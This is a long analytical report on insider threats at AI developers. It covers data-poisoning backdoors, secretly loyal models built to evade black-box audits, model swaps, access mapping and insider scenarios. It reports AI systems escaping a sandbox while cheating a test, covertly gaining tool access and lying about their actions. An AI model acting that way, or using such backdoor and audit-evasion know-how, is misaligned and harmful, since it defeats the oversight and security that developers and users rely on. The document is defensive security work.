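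One of the follow-up experiments is closer to an insider's position. The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through post-training, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this kind of training data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied.

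These results are a good reason not to judge a data worker's power by the fraction of the dataset they handle. Even someone who contributes only 500 examples out of 50 million may have a significant effect on the model.

The study also has limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and the other backdoor tested in pre-training, switching from English to German, was not much more complicated. A subtler behaviour might need far more examples. The models were also small. At two bytes each, 13 billion parameters take up about 26 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Earlier studies conflict on whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, and the researchers did not test this. They acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a successful attack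 from beginning to end.

They also assumed that the attacker could already alter the data, so the experiment did not measure how often contractors try to do so or how often a reviewer would catch them.

### Finding and removing a hidden trigger

The most extensive evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020 to find hidden triggers in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, found that the most successful method was to work backwards from a model to the input that sets off the bad behaviour. This is computationally infeasible for large language models because they accept so many possible inputs. Removing a trigger is also an unsolved problem. The methods the teams tried can reduce the danger but cannot guarantee that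 the model is clean.

The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them. An image model may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and an attacker can exploit such shortcuts much as they would a planted trigger. So a developer that finds what looks like a backdoor may not be able to tell whether an employee put it there.

However, Reese and colleagues tested models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. This is some evidence that the danger is still mostly theoretical, though the evidence would be stronger if the detection methods worked better on large models.

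A developer has one big advantage over the TrojAI teams, who assumed that a defender often can't see how the model was trained. The developer can keep its data, code and checkpoints, compare them, and retrain from a point before the change. This can be very expensive, and it requires accurate records of who changed what and when.

### Could a senior insider give a model a hidden loyalty?

The most alarming integrity scenario is a secretly loyal model, which Kwon and colleagues define in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor, whom they call the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

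Secret loyalties vary in how many circumstances activate them and in how much freedom the model has to choose its actions, according to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. An ordinary backdoor has a fixed trigger and a fixed response. At the other extreme, a model constantly uses its own judgement about when and how to help its principal.

Researchers have already built crude models with secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes how they trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen 2.5, to encourage users towards extreme harmful actions that favoured a particular politician. The models did this only under narrow conditions and otherwise acted as normal assistants. The researchers then tried several auditing methods that rely on a model's outputs, including direct questioning and automated probing. Kwon and colleagues say that proof-of-concept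 loyalties that evade such audits are already possible in open models.

Nobody has demonstrated the extreme version, a model that schemes for somebody else. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence, awareness of their situation and independence to do this, but may acquire them in the near future. They also point out that a consistent political bias is fairly easy to find, because an evaluator can ask the model about politics many times. An insider who wanted a loyalty to go unnoticed would have to make it narrow, which limits its usefulness, or make the model clever enough to hide it.

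The argument for watching senior people is based on their access. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names company leaders and state actors as the main concern. Executives and technical leads can reach the training systems and bypass security and monitoring requirements. They will also be among the last people at the company to be replaced by AI. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them.

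One could argue that the researcher who works on the training pipeline every day is a greater danger than the chief executive, because executives seldom write training code. A chief executive who wanted a loyal model would need help from engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell somebody. Banerjee and Aarne accept part of this argument. They say that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access, and that their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

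The reply gets weaker as AI systems do more of the work. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that a chief executive could use AI research and hacking capabilities to instil loyalties that others cannot detect. The executive would then need fewer human accomplices. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Writing most of the code is still far from secretly running a training project for one person. But the right question is how many people an executive would need to persuade, and a developer can answer it for its own training pipeline.

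### Changes after the last test

An insider in the release pipeline can change the system prompt, as somebody did twice with Grok, or switch off a filter, all without influencing training. Such changes are quick to reverse once somebody notices them, but one that affects a single customer might last much longer than the Grok changes did.

Some of these changes are more serious than their size suggests because developers do much of their testing before release, and an insider can make the changes after the last test. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the approved one. The developer's test results would then describe a model that its customers aren't using. Comparing the deployed file with a signed record of the approved one should reveal the swap, unless the attacker can also alter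 the record.

### What staff could do with an unrestricted model

Employees can also cause harm simply by using a model. Companies typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for six weeks before announcing it.

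Evaluators use versions of models without safety filters, which developers call "helpful-only". Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. A malicious employee with access to that version could ask it for help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack without having to steal anything.

Transformer reports that in July 2026, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into a database at Hugging Face. The models did this while cheating on a test, and the report doesn't suggest that any employee wanted it. But the incident shows that models of this type can break into a real company, an ability that a malicious employee would want to use in a cyberattack.

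An insider gains little from an internal model if a public one will help with the same task. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend comparing internal models with public ones on dangerous tasks. They also want developers to tell regulators roughly how many people can use an internal model, retrain it or access its weights, and how many have versions with weaker safeguards. Those figures would be useful to the developer too, since far more people may be able to query an unrestricted model than to copy it.

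Misuse of this kind is easier to observe than a leaked insight, because the developer runs the model on its own machines and can record every request. It also stops when the developer closes the account, whereas a stolen model keeps working. However, Delaney and colleagues note that internal models help produce training data, tests and code for their successors, so an insider who corrupts one model may also corrupt the next.

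### Keys, permissions and logs

An access control system is valuable to an insider mainly because it provides access to other targets. If an administrator can give himself access to the weights, the training data and the release pipeline, control of the system is worth at least as much to him as the most valuable of these. It may be worth less than all of them together, because he might be caught after using it once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat attacks on the access control system as a separate category.

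Permissions don't give administrators the skill or knowledge that some attacks require. An administrator can open a folder of training data without knowing how to plant a useful backdoor, and can't look up what colleagues know but haven't written down. Administrators are therefore most dangerous when an attack only requires copying or deleting the target, or when they work with somebody who has the missing skill.

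An insider who can delete or rewrite logs makes every other theft harder to discover. Google's investigators could reconstruct Ding's uploads only because the records still existed. Tampering with logs also makes corruption harder to repair, because nobody can tell which checkpoint was the last good one. A developer that kept only one copy of its logs may never recover them, whereas it can issue new keys in an afternoon.

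### Three fears and three orders

A developer that mainly fears losing its lead should rank weights and insights highest. If its most likely rival has plenty of chips and good engineers, insights should come first, because they will improve everything the rival builds. If the rival lacks those resources, weights should come first. The permission system ranks next because compromising it can give access to both. To this developer, tampering with training matters mostly because it can waste time and money, and staff misuse of internal models hardly matters.

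If the main fear is a public catastrophe, the weights of the most dangerous model come first. A thief could remove the safeguards and share the files, and any number of people could then use them indefinitely. Internal models without safety training come second, because an employee's misuse ends when he loses access. One could defend the opposite order, since asking a model for help is much easier than stealing it and the employee may need to succeed only once. The permission system again comes close behind. Most insights rank lower, except those that make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after training, because a small group could cheaply use them to strengthen a public model.

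A developer that mainly fears a corrupted model should rank training data, rewards and code first, then the logs and permissions it would need to find and reverse a change, and then the release pipeline. Permission to replace the weights also matters a great deal, but copying them matters little because it leaves the original unchanged. This order especially suits a company that supplies governments or whose models write much of the world's software.

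The fears can overlap. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case set in 2028, in which a corrupted coding assistant adds subtle security flaws to American software for nine months before anyone finds out. That would be both a failure of integrity and a public catastrophe, and the assistant's developer would probably lose its lead too.

The permission and logging systems are never first in these rankings, but always near the top. A developer that can't agree on what it fears most could reasonably protect these systems early, since they would be almost as important even if it were wrong about the other five targets.

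## How can staff be grouped by access?

Once a developer has listed its targets, it has to work out who can reach each one. NPSA, the British government's adviser on protective security, recommends asking which roles' access gives the greatest opportunity to carry out each threat. Access is only part of the danger. *Risk assessment for personnel security* (2009), a guide from NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, divides likelihood into intent, capability and opportunity, and defines opportunity as a person's access combined with the vulnerability of their surroundings. But an employer can look up who has access and can mostly only guess at intent, so access is the best basis for grouping staff, as long as nobody takes membership of a powerful group as a sign of dishonesty.

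### Why job titles mislead

Grouping staff by job title is quickest, but it can put people with very different access in the same group. "Engineering" at an AI developer, for example, could include both the person who maintains the company website and the person who restarts training runs. At the lowest of its five security levels, RAND (2024) asks for little more than grouping by job title, with permissions that follow a few predefined roles such as engineering, human resources and IT.

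Staff with modest job titles can also have extensive access. An intern at ByteDance, for example, could allegedly change his team's training code. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, gives its users full access to the weights. An interpretability researcher can therefore copy a model, which her manager may not realize.

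Seniority is also an unreliable guide to access. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security (the article is available as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Employees said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Altman outranks Brockman and Stuckey, but an analysis of who could waive a security rule should probably start with those two.

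NPSA also organises its method around job roles. It assesses each role's access to critical assets, the risks the role poses and whether the existing countermeasures are enough. This works well if the security team defines roles by what people do and what they can access, but badly if it copies the list of roles from the personnel department.

### A table of roles against targets

NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* follows an invented manufacturer with about 500 people. Its security manager lists the company's assets, sorts them into categories, identifies the threats and only then assesses the roles. An AI developer can work in the same order, using the six targets as the columns of a table and its roles as the rows. Each cell then contains one or more of four marks:

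- Read: the person can see the target or copy it. For an internal model, this includes sending it requests.
- Change: the person can alter, replace or delete it.
- Approve: the person's consent allows somebody else to act.
- Administer: the person decides who has the other three permissions, or runs the system that enforces them.

A single score for access would hide important differences. Someone who can only read the training data can leak it but can't plant a backdoor in it. The insider acts listed in NPSA (2023) include disclosing information, corrupting a process and helping a third party reach an asset. Disclosing information requires permission to read it, and corrupting a process usually requires permission to change it, but someone with only a building key may be able to help an outsider.

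The security team can fill in a first draft by asking managers what each role needs. It should then compare the draft with what people can really do, because the two are likely to differ.

### Finding effective access

Effective access is everything a person can actually reach, by any route. At its second security level, RAND expects a security team to track which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes can access which resources. Its definition of a "sensitive interaction" covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security.

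It makes sense to group staff by starting at the target and working back to the people who can reach it. For model weights, the team first asks who can open the files, then who can edit the programs that open them and who can change the permissions on the files or the programs.

Group memberships are the easiest route to trace. Companies usually give permissions to groups of accounts, and one group can contain another. Suppose the checkpoint folder is open to a group called "training", which contains a group called "evaluation", and somebody once added the summer interns to "evaluation". The interns can now read the checkpoints, although nobody decided that they should.

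Actions taken through a shared service account are harder to trace to a person. A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly job that tests every new checkpoint. Anyone who can edit that job may be able to use the account's permissions, and the log may record only the account's name. The team therefore needs a list of the people who can use each service account.

Staff who can grant access to an asset count as having access to it. The trace for weights should therefore include identity administrators and any team leader who can add members to the "training" group.

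A software permission system doesn't show who can physically enter a room. A technician in a server room may be unable to log in to anything, and encryption should make a stolen disk useless to him, but he can still switch off the machines. An executive meeting room also belongs in the table, as OpenAI's discovery of a recorder showed.

The result resembles a map with arrows from people to groups, groups to accounts, and accounts to targets. A person's effective access is every target they can reach by following the arrows. The map should record which arrows require a second person's approval. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, proposes limiting the number of people who can "unilaterally" access model weights. Someone who needs a colleague's approval has weaker access than someone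 who can act alone, but the difference is small if the colleague approves every request without checking it.

### What OpenAI's employees could see

The most detailed public account of effective access at an AI developer is a November 2026 Reuters article carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anyone with access to the code could therefore see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-storage service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack.

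OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts can be true. In the table, everyone with access to the monorepo would have a "read" mark for training code and at least some algorithmic insights, but not for weights. The main disagreement is over how much the remaining material would help a rival, which outsiders can't settle. Reuters didn't report how many employees had access to the code.

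One incident suggests that material available to all staff can be valuable. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company. If so, every employee could have read those details.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the same problem at an invented company, FrontierOrg. It has good conventional security, with encrypted messages and a second login check, but no internal barriers between projects. An attacker who takes over any one employee's account can therefore read every team's techniques. In a similar case, the security firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and gained access to some internal systems, including the monorepo. A trace of effective access at OpenAI should therefore include employees' ChatGPT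 accounts.

### AI agents that act for employees

The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but Reuters points out that AI agents can now sift through that much material. An agent can thus make an employee's access more dangerous by finding things that he was always permitted to open but would never have located. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

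An agent that logs in with an employee's own credentials has the same access as the employee, so its access already appears in that employee's row. An agent with its own credentials is more like a shared service account. If 500 people can direct a coding agent that has permission to start training jobs, all 500 can start training jobs unless the agent's software first checks each person's permissions. The trace should also include anyone who can edit the agent's standing instructions.

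AI agents may also need their own rows. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that a model with authorised access poses the same kind of risk as a human insider, and that most existing definitions of an insider exclude models because they refer only to people. They cite experiments in which models covertly gained access to restricted tools or lied about what they had done. They acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use, and they are writing about government agencies rather than developers. But Shah and colleagues also recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider and limiting its access.

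To rank its staff, a developer needs a list of its AI agents that shows what each can do and who can direct it. The developer can use the same list to study what an agent might do against everyone's wishes.

### Contractors, cloud staff, leavers and executives

Contractors belong in whichever row matches their access, so one who writes training examples goes in the same row as the developer's own data staff. RAND's third level similarly requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could access sensitive material to have security comparable to the developer's own.

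Cloud and data-centre staff are easy to forget because another company employs them. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of unreleased models outside OpenAI and its technology partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Any Microsoft employees who could reach those weights therefore belonged in OpenAI's table. A developer may not know these people's names, but it can add a row for the provider and ask how many of its staff have each kind of access. Technicians who replace disks should be listed separately from administrators who control the software that the developer's own software runs on.

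People who leave should stay in the table until the developer has closed every route, including any laptop that still works, as Ding's did. Their mark for insights should remain after that for as long as what they remember is valuable. People who change teams pose a similar problem, because they remember their old work and often keep their old permissions. For the most sensitive projects at the highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest a formal review of each transfer and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period.

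Executives may have few permissions in the access system and still get almost anything done by asking. Some of this power is deliberate. At RAND's third level, several people, including a key executive, must approve copying a full set of weights. An executive who can order an exception to a rule is a bigger concern. DT Next reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible, and the employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

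Nobody in that exchange needed a password or a change of permissions. The team should therefore give an "approve" mark to everyone who can order an exception in practice, regardless of the written policy. It should also note whether the person receiving the order could refuse it.

### An invented developer of 1,000 people

The following table describes an invented company, and its figures are not estimates for any real developer. It excludes the cloud provider's staff. "Part" means most members of the group can access only what relates to their own work.

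| Group | People | Model weights | Algorithmic insights | Training data, rewards and code | Release pipeline | Internal models without safety training | Keys, permissions and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and cluster administrators | 20 | Read, change, administer | Read (part) | Read, change | None | Read | Read (part) |
| Research engineers who can read weights | 180 | Read | Read | Read, change, approve | None | Read | None |
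| Release engineers | 30 | None | Read (part) | None | Read, change | None | None |
| Data and post-training staff | 150 | None | Read (part) | Read, change | None | Read | None |
| Researchers without weight access | 320 | None | Read | Read | None | Read (evaluators only) | None |
| Security and identity administrators | 25 | Administer | Administer | Administer | Administer | Administer | Read, change, administer |
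| Others, including executives | 275 | Approve (executives) | Read (part) | None | Approve (executives) | None | Approve (executives) |

Release engineers have no mark for weights because they load the approved model through a tool that doesn't let them open the files. If they could bypass that restriction, all 30 would need a "read" mark.

Suppose the company's official list of people with permission to read weights contains the 20 administrators and 140 research engineers, 160 people in all. The security team then traces the service accounts and finds another 40 research engineers who can run jobs under an account that reads checkpoints. The 25 security and identity administrators can also grant themselves permission, so 225 people can reach the weights in practice, about 40% more than are on the official list.

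The numbers in the other columns are very different. Half the workforce, made up of the 180 research engineers and the 320 researchers without weight access, can read most of the company's algorithmic insights. Everyone else can read or obtain at least some of them. If the company took weight access away from every research engineer, all 500 people would still know how it trains its models.

A group of 350 people can change the training data, rewards or code, and 150 of them have no access to weights. A company that thought only about theft might give those 150 little attention. The 25 security and identity administrators are 2.5% of the workforce but can administer all six targets.

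### How fine should the groups be?

The table above has 42 cells, which a small team can check. With a row for each person, it would have 6,000 cells. Anthropic has divided insiders into only two classes, based on their access to the systems that handle weights. This is simple, but it puts data contractors and receptionists in the same class.

A sensible rule is to split a group only if the two halves could do different harm or would need different controls. The 180 research engineers can all read weights, but 40 of them can do so only through one service account. Those 40 are worth listing separately while the company decides whether to close that route, and worth merging back into the larger group if it leaves the route open.

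The mark "read" can also be too broad. At its third level, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a strict limit on output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. RAND says that direct read access makes copying trivial, so the invented company should compare its 200 readers with the limit of 20 rather than 100.

The column for insights may also need to be divided. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest possible boundaries between new model designs and methods of processing training data, or between existing capabilities and future research. They expect the number of compartments to vary significantly between organisations. Drawing these boundaries in the table is of little use if the company doesn't enforce them. At FrontierOrg, before it has any compartments, someone pastes an entire training recipe into a channel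 that dozens of employees can see. A table showing that only one team had access to the recipe would then be wrong.

A row with only two people in it can look like an accusation against them, but sometimes a row for one person is necessary. If one engineer can both change the reward code and approve a release, separate rows for those two kinds of access don't show that he could do both without a colleague's help. The team should search for such combinations before it puts people into groups.

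### How quickly the table goes out of date

Suppose 3% of a developer's staff join, leave or change jobs each month, these changes affect people at random, and nobody updates the table. After six months, the table will be wrong about roughly 17% of the staff (1 − 0.97^6), or 170 people in a company of 1,000. The 3% is invented, but a fast-growing company could easily exceed it.

Access can also change while staff stay in the same jobs. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing models, and that the company did not always check the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. A modified tool, a new cluster, a new agent or an extra copy of the weights on a research server can create a new route to a target.

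The security team should therefore generate as much of the table as it can from the access system, perhaps every night, and spend its time on what software can't track, such as who can enter which rooms, what people remember and whose orders they follow. RAND recommends frequently removing unnecessary permissions at its second security level and making people periodically renew sensitive ones at its third. Expiry dates help keep the table accurate because they eventually remove forgotten permissions.

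The finished table is sensitive because a foreign intelligence service that wanted to recruit someone at the invented company could use it to narrow 1,000 people down to 20 or 25. Only the few staff who maintain the table should be able to see the names behind each row.

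## How are insider scenarios listed?

A table of access groups shows what people can reach, but a developer also needs a list of scenarios to show what harm they might do. A security team that just writes down its worries will probably include the latest incident in the news and miss dangers that have never made the news. Four methods help it write a better list. Attack trees start from a harm, STRIDE from the parts of a system, MITRE's catalogues from earlier attacks, and the critical path from the attacker's life.

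### Attack trees

An attack tree breaks a harm down into the conditions it needs. Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) uses the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, goes at the top, and the ways to achieve it go underneath. A thief could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that he can open it later. He needs only one of these, so they form an OR node. But to learn the combination by eavesdropping, he has to both overhear a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers during it, so these two conditions form an AND node.

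Once a team has estimated the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree, it can calculate the cost of the goal. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the company paid that person so well that the bribe had to be $80,000, the thief would switch to threats, and the cost of the cheapest attack would rise only to $60,000. A team that looked only at bribery would overestimate what the pay rise achieved.

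At an AI developer, the top of one tree might be "somebody outside the company has a working copy of the weights". This requires three conditions: someone gains access to the files, a copy leaves the developer's control, and nobody stops it in time. A weight administrator, a research engineer, or a security administrator who gave himself permission could meet the first condition. If the security administrator also controls the alerts, he appears under the third condition too. People who appear in several branches deserve particular attention because they can do alone what others would need help to do.

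The method misses any attack the team fails to imagine. Schneier admits there is always a chance of forgetting an attack, and recommends giving the tree to somebody else to extend, perhaps over several months. Each goal also needs its own tree, so a team that draws one only for stolen weights will miss the scenario in which a data worker plants a hidden behaviour.

### STRIDE

In STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, analysts check each component of a system against six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the name.

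| Threat | Meaning | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An employee scans an absent colleague's badge |
| Tampering | Changing something without permission | A data worker alters training examples |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | Twenty people share an account, so the log can't show who used it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing something secret | An engineer copies a checkpoint |
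| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | A dismissed administrator deletes checkpoints |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining a permission one shouldn't have | An identity administrator adds himself to the group that can read weights |

Applying STRIDE to an AI developer's six targets produces 36 questions, which a small team can work through. The method is good at finding harms other than theft, because even a company preoccupied with its weights has to ask who could corrupt its training data or delete its logs.

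STRIDE is weaker at identifying threats from people who misuse legitimate permissions. Analysts usually draw people as entities outside the system, and ask only whether someone could impersonate them and whether they could deny what they did. A research engineer who copies weights he has permission to read has impersonated nobody and gained no new permission. The team can still list this scenario under "information disclosure", but only if it remembers that people authorized to see a secret can also leak it.

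Going through components one at a time also splits up attacks that involve several of them. If an administrator switches off an alert so a colleague can copy the weights, STRIDE puts the alert under "tampering" and the weights under "information disclosure", and nothing connects the two entries. An attack tree would put both under the same goal.

### MITRE's catalogues of known attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against computer systems. ATT&CK groups these techniques by the attacker's purpose at each stage, such as getting into a network or taking data out. ATLAS is the equivalent for attacks on AI systems.

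With these catalogues, a team doesn't have to rely on its imagination, but they cover attacks by outsiders better than attacks by insiders. For example, ATT&CK lists the use of a legitimate account as a technique. An intruder has to work to get such an account, but an insider is given one on the first day. The catalogues are also of little help with a researcher who remembers a training recipe and describes it at his next job, because he may never do anything unusual on a computer.

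RAND drew on both catalogues in 2024 but did not organise its own list around them, because it wanted to focus on the theft of weights and avoid extra terminology for readers outside the security industry. The same reasons apply to a scenario list that executives must read. A catalogue is probably more useful at the end, when the team can check it for kinds of harm they overlooked.

### The critical path

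None of these methods explains why an employee would want to harm his employer. An influential model of motive comes from Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article that the CIA's journal published in 2015. They reviewed cases of espionage, sabotage and violence by insiders and found a common sequence:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or contacts with a hostile group.
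2. Stressors, such as debt, a bereavement or a poor performance review.
3. Concerning behaviour, such as quarrels with colleagues or breaches of security rules.
4. A problematic response by the organisation, which might ignore the behaviour or make matters worse.
5. The hostile act.

The risk grows as these factors accumulate, and the employer's response can reduce it or make it worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he attacked its systems, and he said afterwards that security staff had humiliated him. They also cite a study in which dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical computer systems. This is a good reason for an AI developer to list a scenario in which a newly dismissed administrator deletes checkpoints.

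Parts of the model fit the known AI cases. ByteDance said its intern resented how his team allocated computing resources, which would count as a professional stressor. Google interviewed Ding in December 2023 and then closed the case without finding his earlier uploads, which looks like a problematic response.

Other insiders never follow the path. Shaw and Sellers's claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts" seems too strong. An agent trained by a foreign service before he applied for the job may be under no unusual stress. According to xAI, the employee who made the first change to Grok's prompt thought he was helping. Careless employees don't fit the model either, because they don't intend a hostile act.

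The statistics behind the model also describe only people whom investigators caught. In one study, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government, but most loyal employees have probably had one too. Shaw and Sellers accept that the ability to predict who will act is not well established, and that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever do harm. A later summary from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, adds "crime scripts", the steps that accompany an insider's act, which brings the model closer to an attack tree.

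The critical path is therefore better for adding motives to a list than for finding every scenario. Shaw and Sellers suggest that intelligence officers could also use its factors to decide whom to recruit. A foreign service interested in an AI developer might look for the same signs of stress as the developer's own managers.

### How RAND built its lists

RAND's two lists are the most thorough public lists of ways to steal from an AI developer. For the 2024 list, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers. Only two specialized in insider threats.

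RAND gathered possible routes to a model's weights from these experts and from published work. It kept routes with evidence of use in a real attack, though not necessarily against an AI company. It also kept routes that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. This left 38 routes in nine categories, from unpatched software to armed break-ins.

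Although only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, RAND found growing agreement that insiders are a significant source of risk and that they can use routes in many of the nine categories. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their opinions varied widely on how feasible it is to recruit or plant someone. The part of the list that deals with recruitment is therefore probably the least certain.

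Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from the 2024 list when they looked for routes to algorithmic insights. Three of their 20 experts knew about human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets. Each route had to pass five tests:

- It directly helps an attacker to learn an insight.
- It is feasible.
- It needs security measures that other routes don't.
- It is new, or works differently for insights than for weights.
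- Security professionals can tell it apart from the others.

The 2026 list has 44 routes, six classed as new and 38 as inherited. But a developer can't combine the two lists by adding the six new routes to the 2024 table. For example, seduction is classed as inherited but isn't in the 2024 table, and several entries in that table are missing from the 2026 list.

Both lists contain single techniques rather than scenarios, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real operation usually combines several. Both studies also concern theft. RAND left out training data poisoning because it is less likely to be part of stealing weights, and the 2026 study includes it only as a way of getting insights out of a company. A developer that relied on these lists alone would therefore have no scenario for a corrupted model.

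### Which routes need an insider?

The routes that most clearly need an insider are in the human intelligence category. In 2024 RAND listed five:

- Bribes and cooperation: somebody pays or persuades an employee to help.
- Extortion: somebody threatens an employee or his family.
- Candidate placement: an outside party trains a person and helps him get a job at the company.
- Organisational leverage: an investor or partner uses its influence over the company to gain access.
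- Organisationally approved access: some or all of the company's leaders knowingly let an outsider in.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the first four and add seduction, former employees, and elicitation, in which someone draws out secrets through apparently innocent conversation. An employee who falls for elicitation may never realise he has revealed anything. Their example of a former employee is an unnamed engineer whom US prosecutors indicted in 2025. The details match Ding's case, but Ding copied his files while he worked at Google, so the example doesn't fit its heading very well.

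Recruitment is easier than many people assume, according to RAND, because a recruiter doesn't have to say whom he works for. He can choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to a plan that supposedly slows it down, and someone who thinks the company is too secretive might agree to make it more open. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour and later threaten to reveal it, so an employee who started out willing may end up being extorted.

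Some routes in other categories also depend on insiders, including vendors with access to a developer's information. The 2026 list includes hidden recording devices, which require someone to enter the building, and coding assistants that reveal restricted material to staff who aren't permitted to see it. RAND spreads careless insiders across other headings, such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, so a team that read only the human intelligence category would miss them.

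### Seven scenarios for the invented developer

A usable scenario states the access group, the motive, the target, the action and the result. "An insider steals AI secrets" is too vague to score, because nobody can say how many people could do it or how much damage it would cause. A scenario doesn't need to describe the method in detail, and doing so would make the list dangerous to circulate and out of date whenever the company changed its software.

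The table applies this form to the invented developer of 1,000 people. The motives are examples, and most of the actions could have others.

| | Group and number of people | Motive | Target | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight administrators (20) | Money from a foreign intelligence service | Model weights | Copies them | A foreign state can run the model without restrictions |
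| 2 | Research engineers (180) | Belief that the model should be public | Model weights | Copies them | Anybody can run the model, and the company can't recall it |
| 3 | Researchers, including research engineers (500) | A better job | Algorithmic insights | Takes them to a rival | The rival builds better models with less computing |
| 4 | Data and post-training staff (150) | Payment by an outside party | Training data and rewards | Plants a hidden behaviour | The released model serves that party in certain situations |
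| 5 | Release engineers (30) | Political conviction | Release pipeline | Ships an altered model | Customers use a model that the company never approved |
| 6 | Security administrators (25) | Threats against family | Keys, permissions and logs | Disables safeguards | Somebody else can steal the weights, and investigators may not find out how |
| 7 | Any employee (1,000) | Money or career advancement | Insights and plans discussed in meetings | Records confidential meetings | An outside party learns them |

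The party an insider means to help may not be the one that receives the weights. The research engineer in scenario 2 might believe he is helping a campaign for openness when the campaigner is a foreign agent. The model would then go to one government and never become public. The team should base the result on who would actually receive the weights, and note the alternative result if it would be much worse.

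The group can also be hard to define. Scenario 4 covers 150 people, but another 200 at this company can change the training data, rewards or code. The team could widen the scenario to all 350 or write a separate one for the other 200. A separate one makes sense if the company checks code changes differently from data changes.

### Merging duplicates

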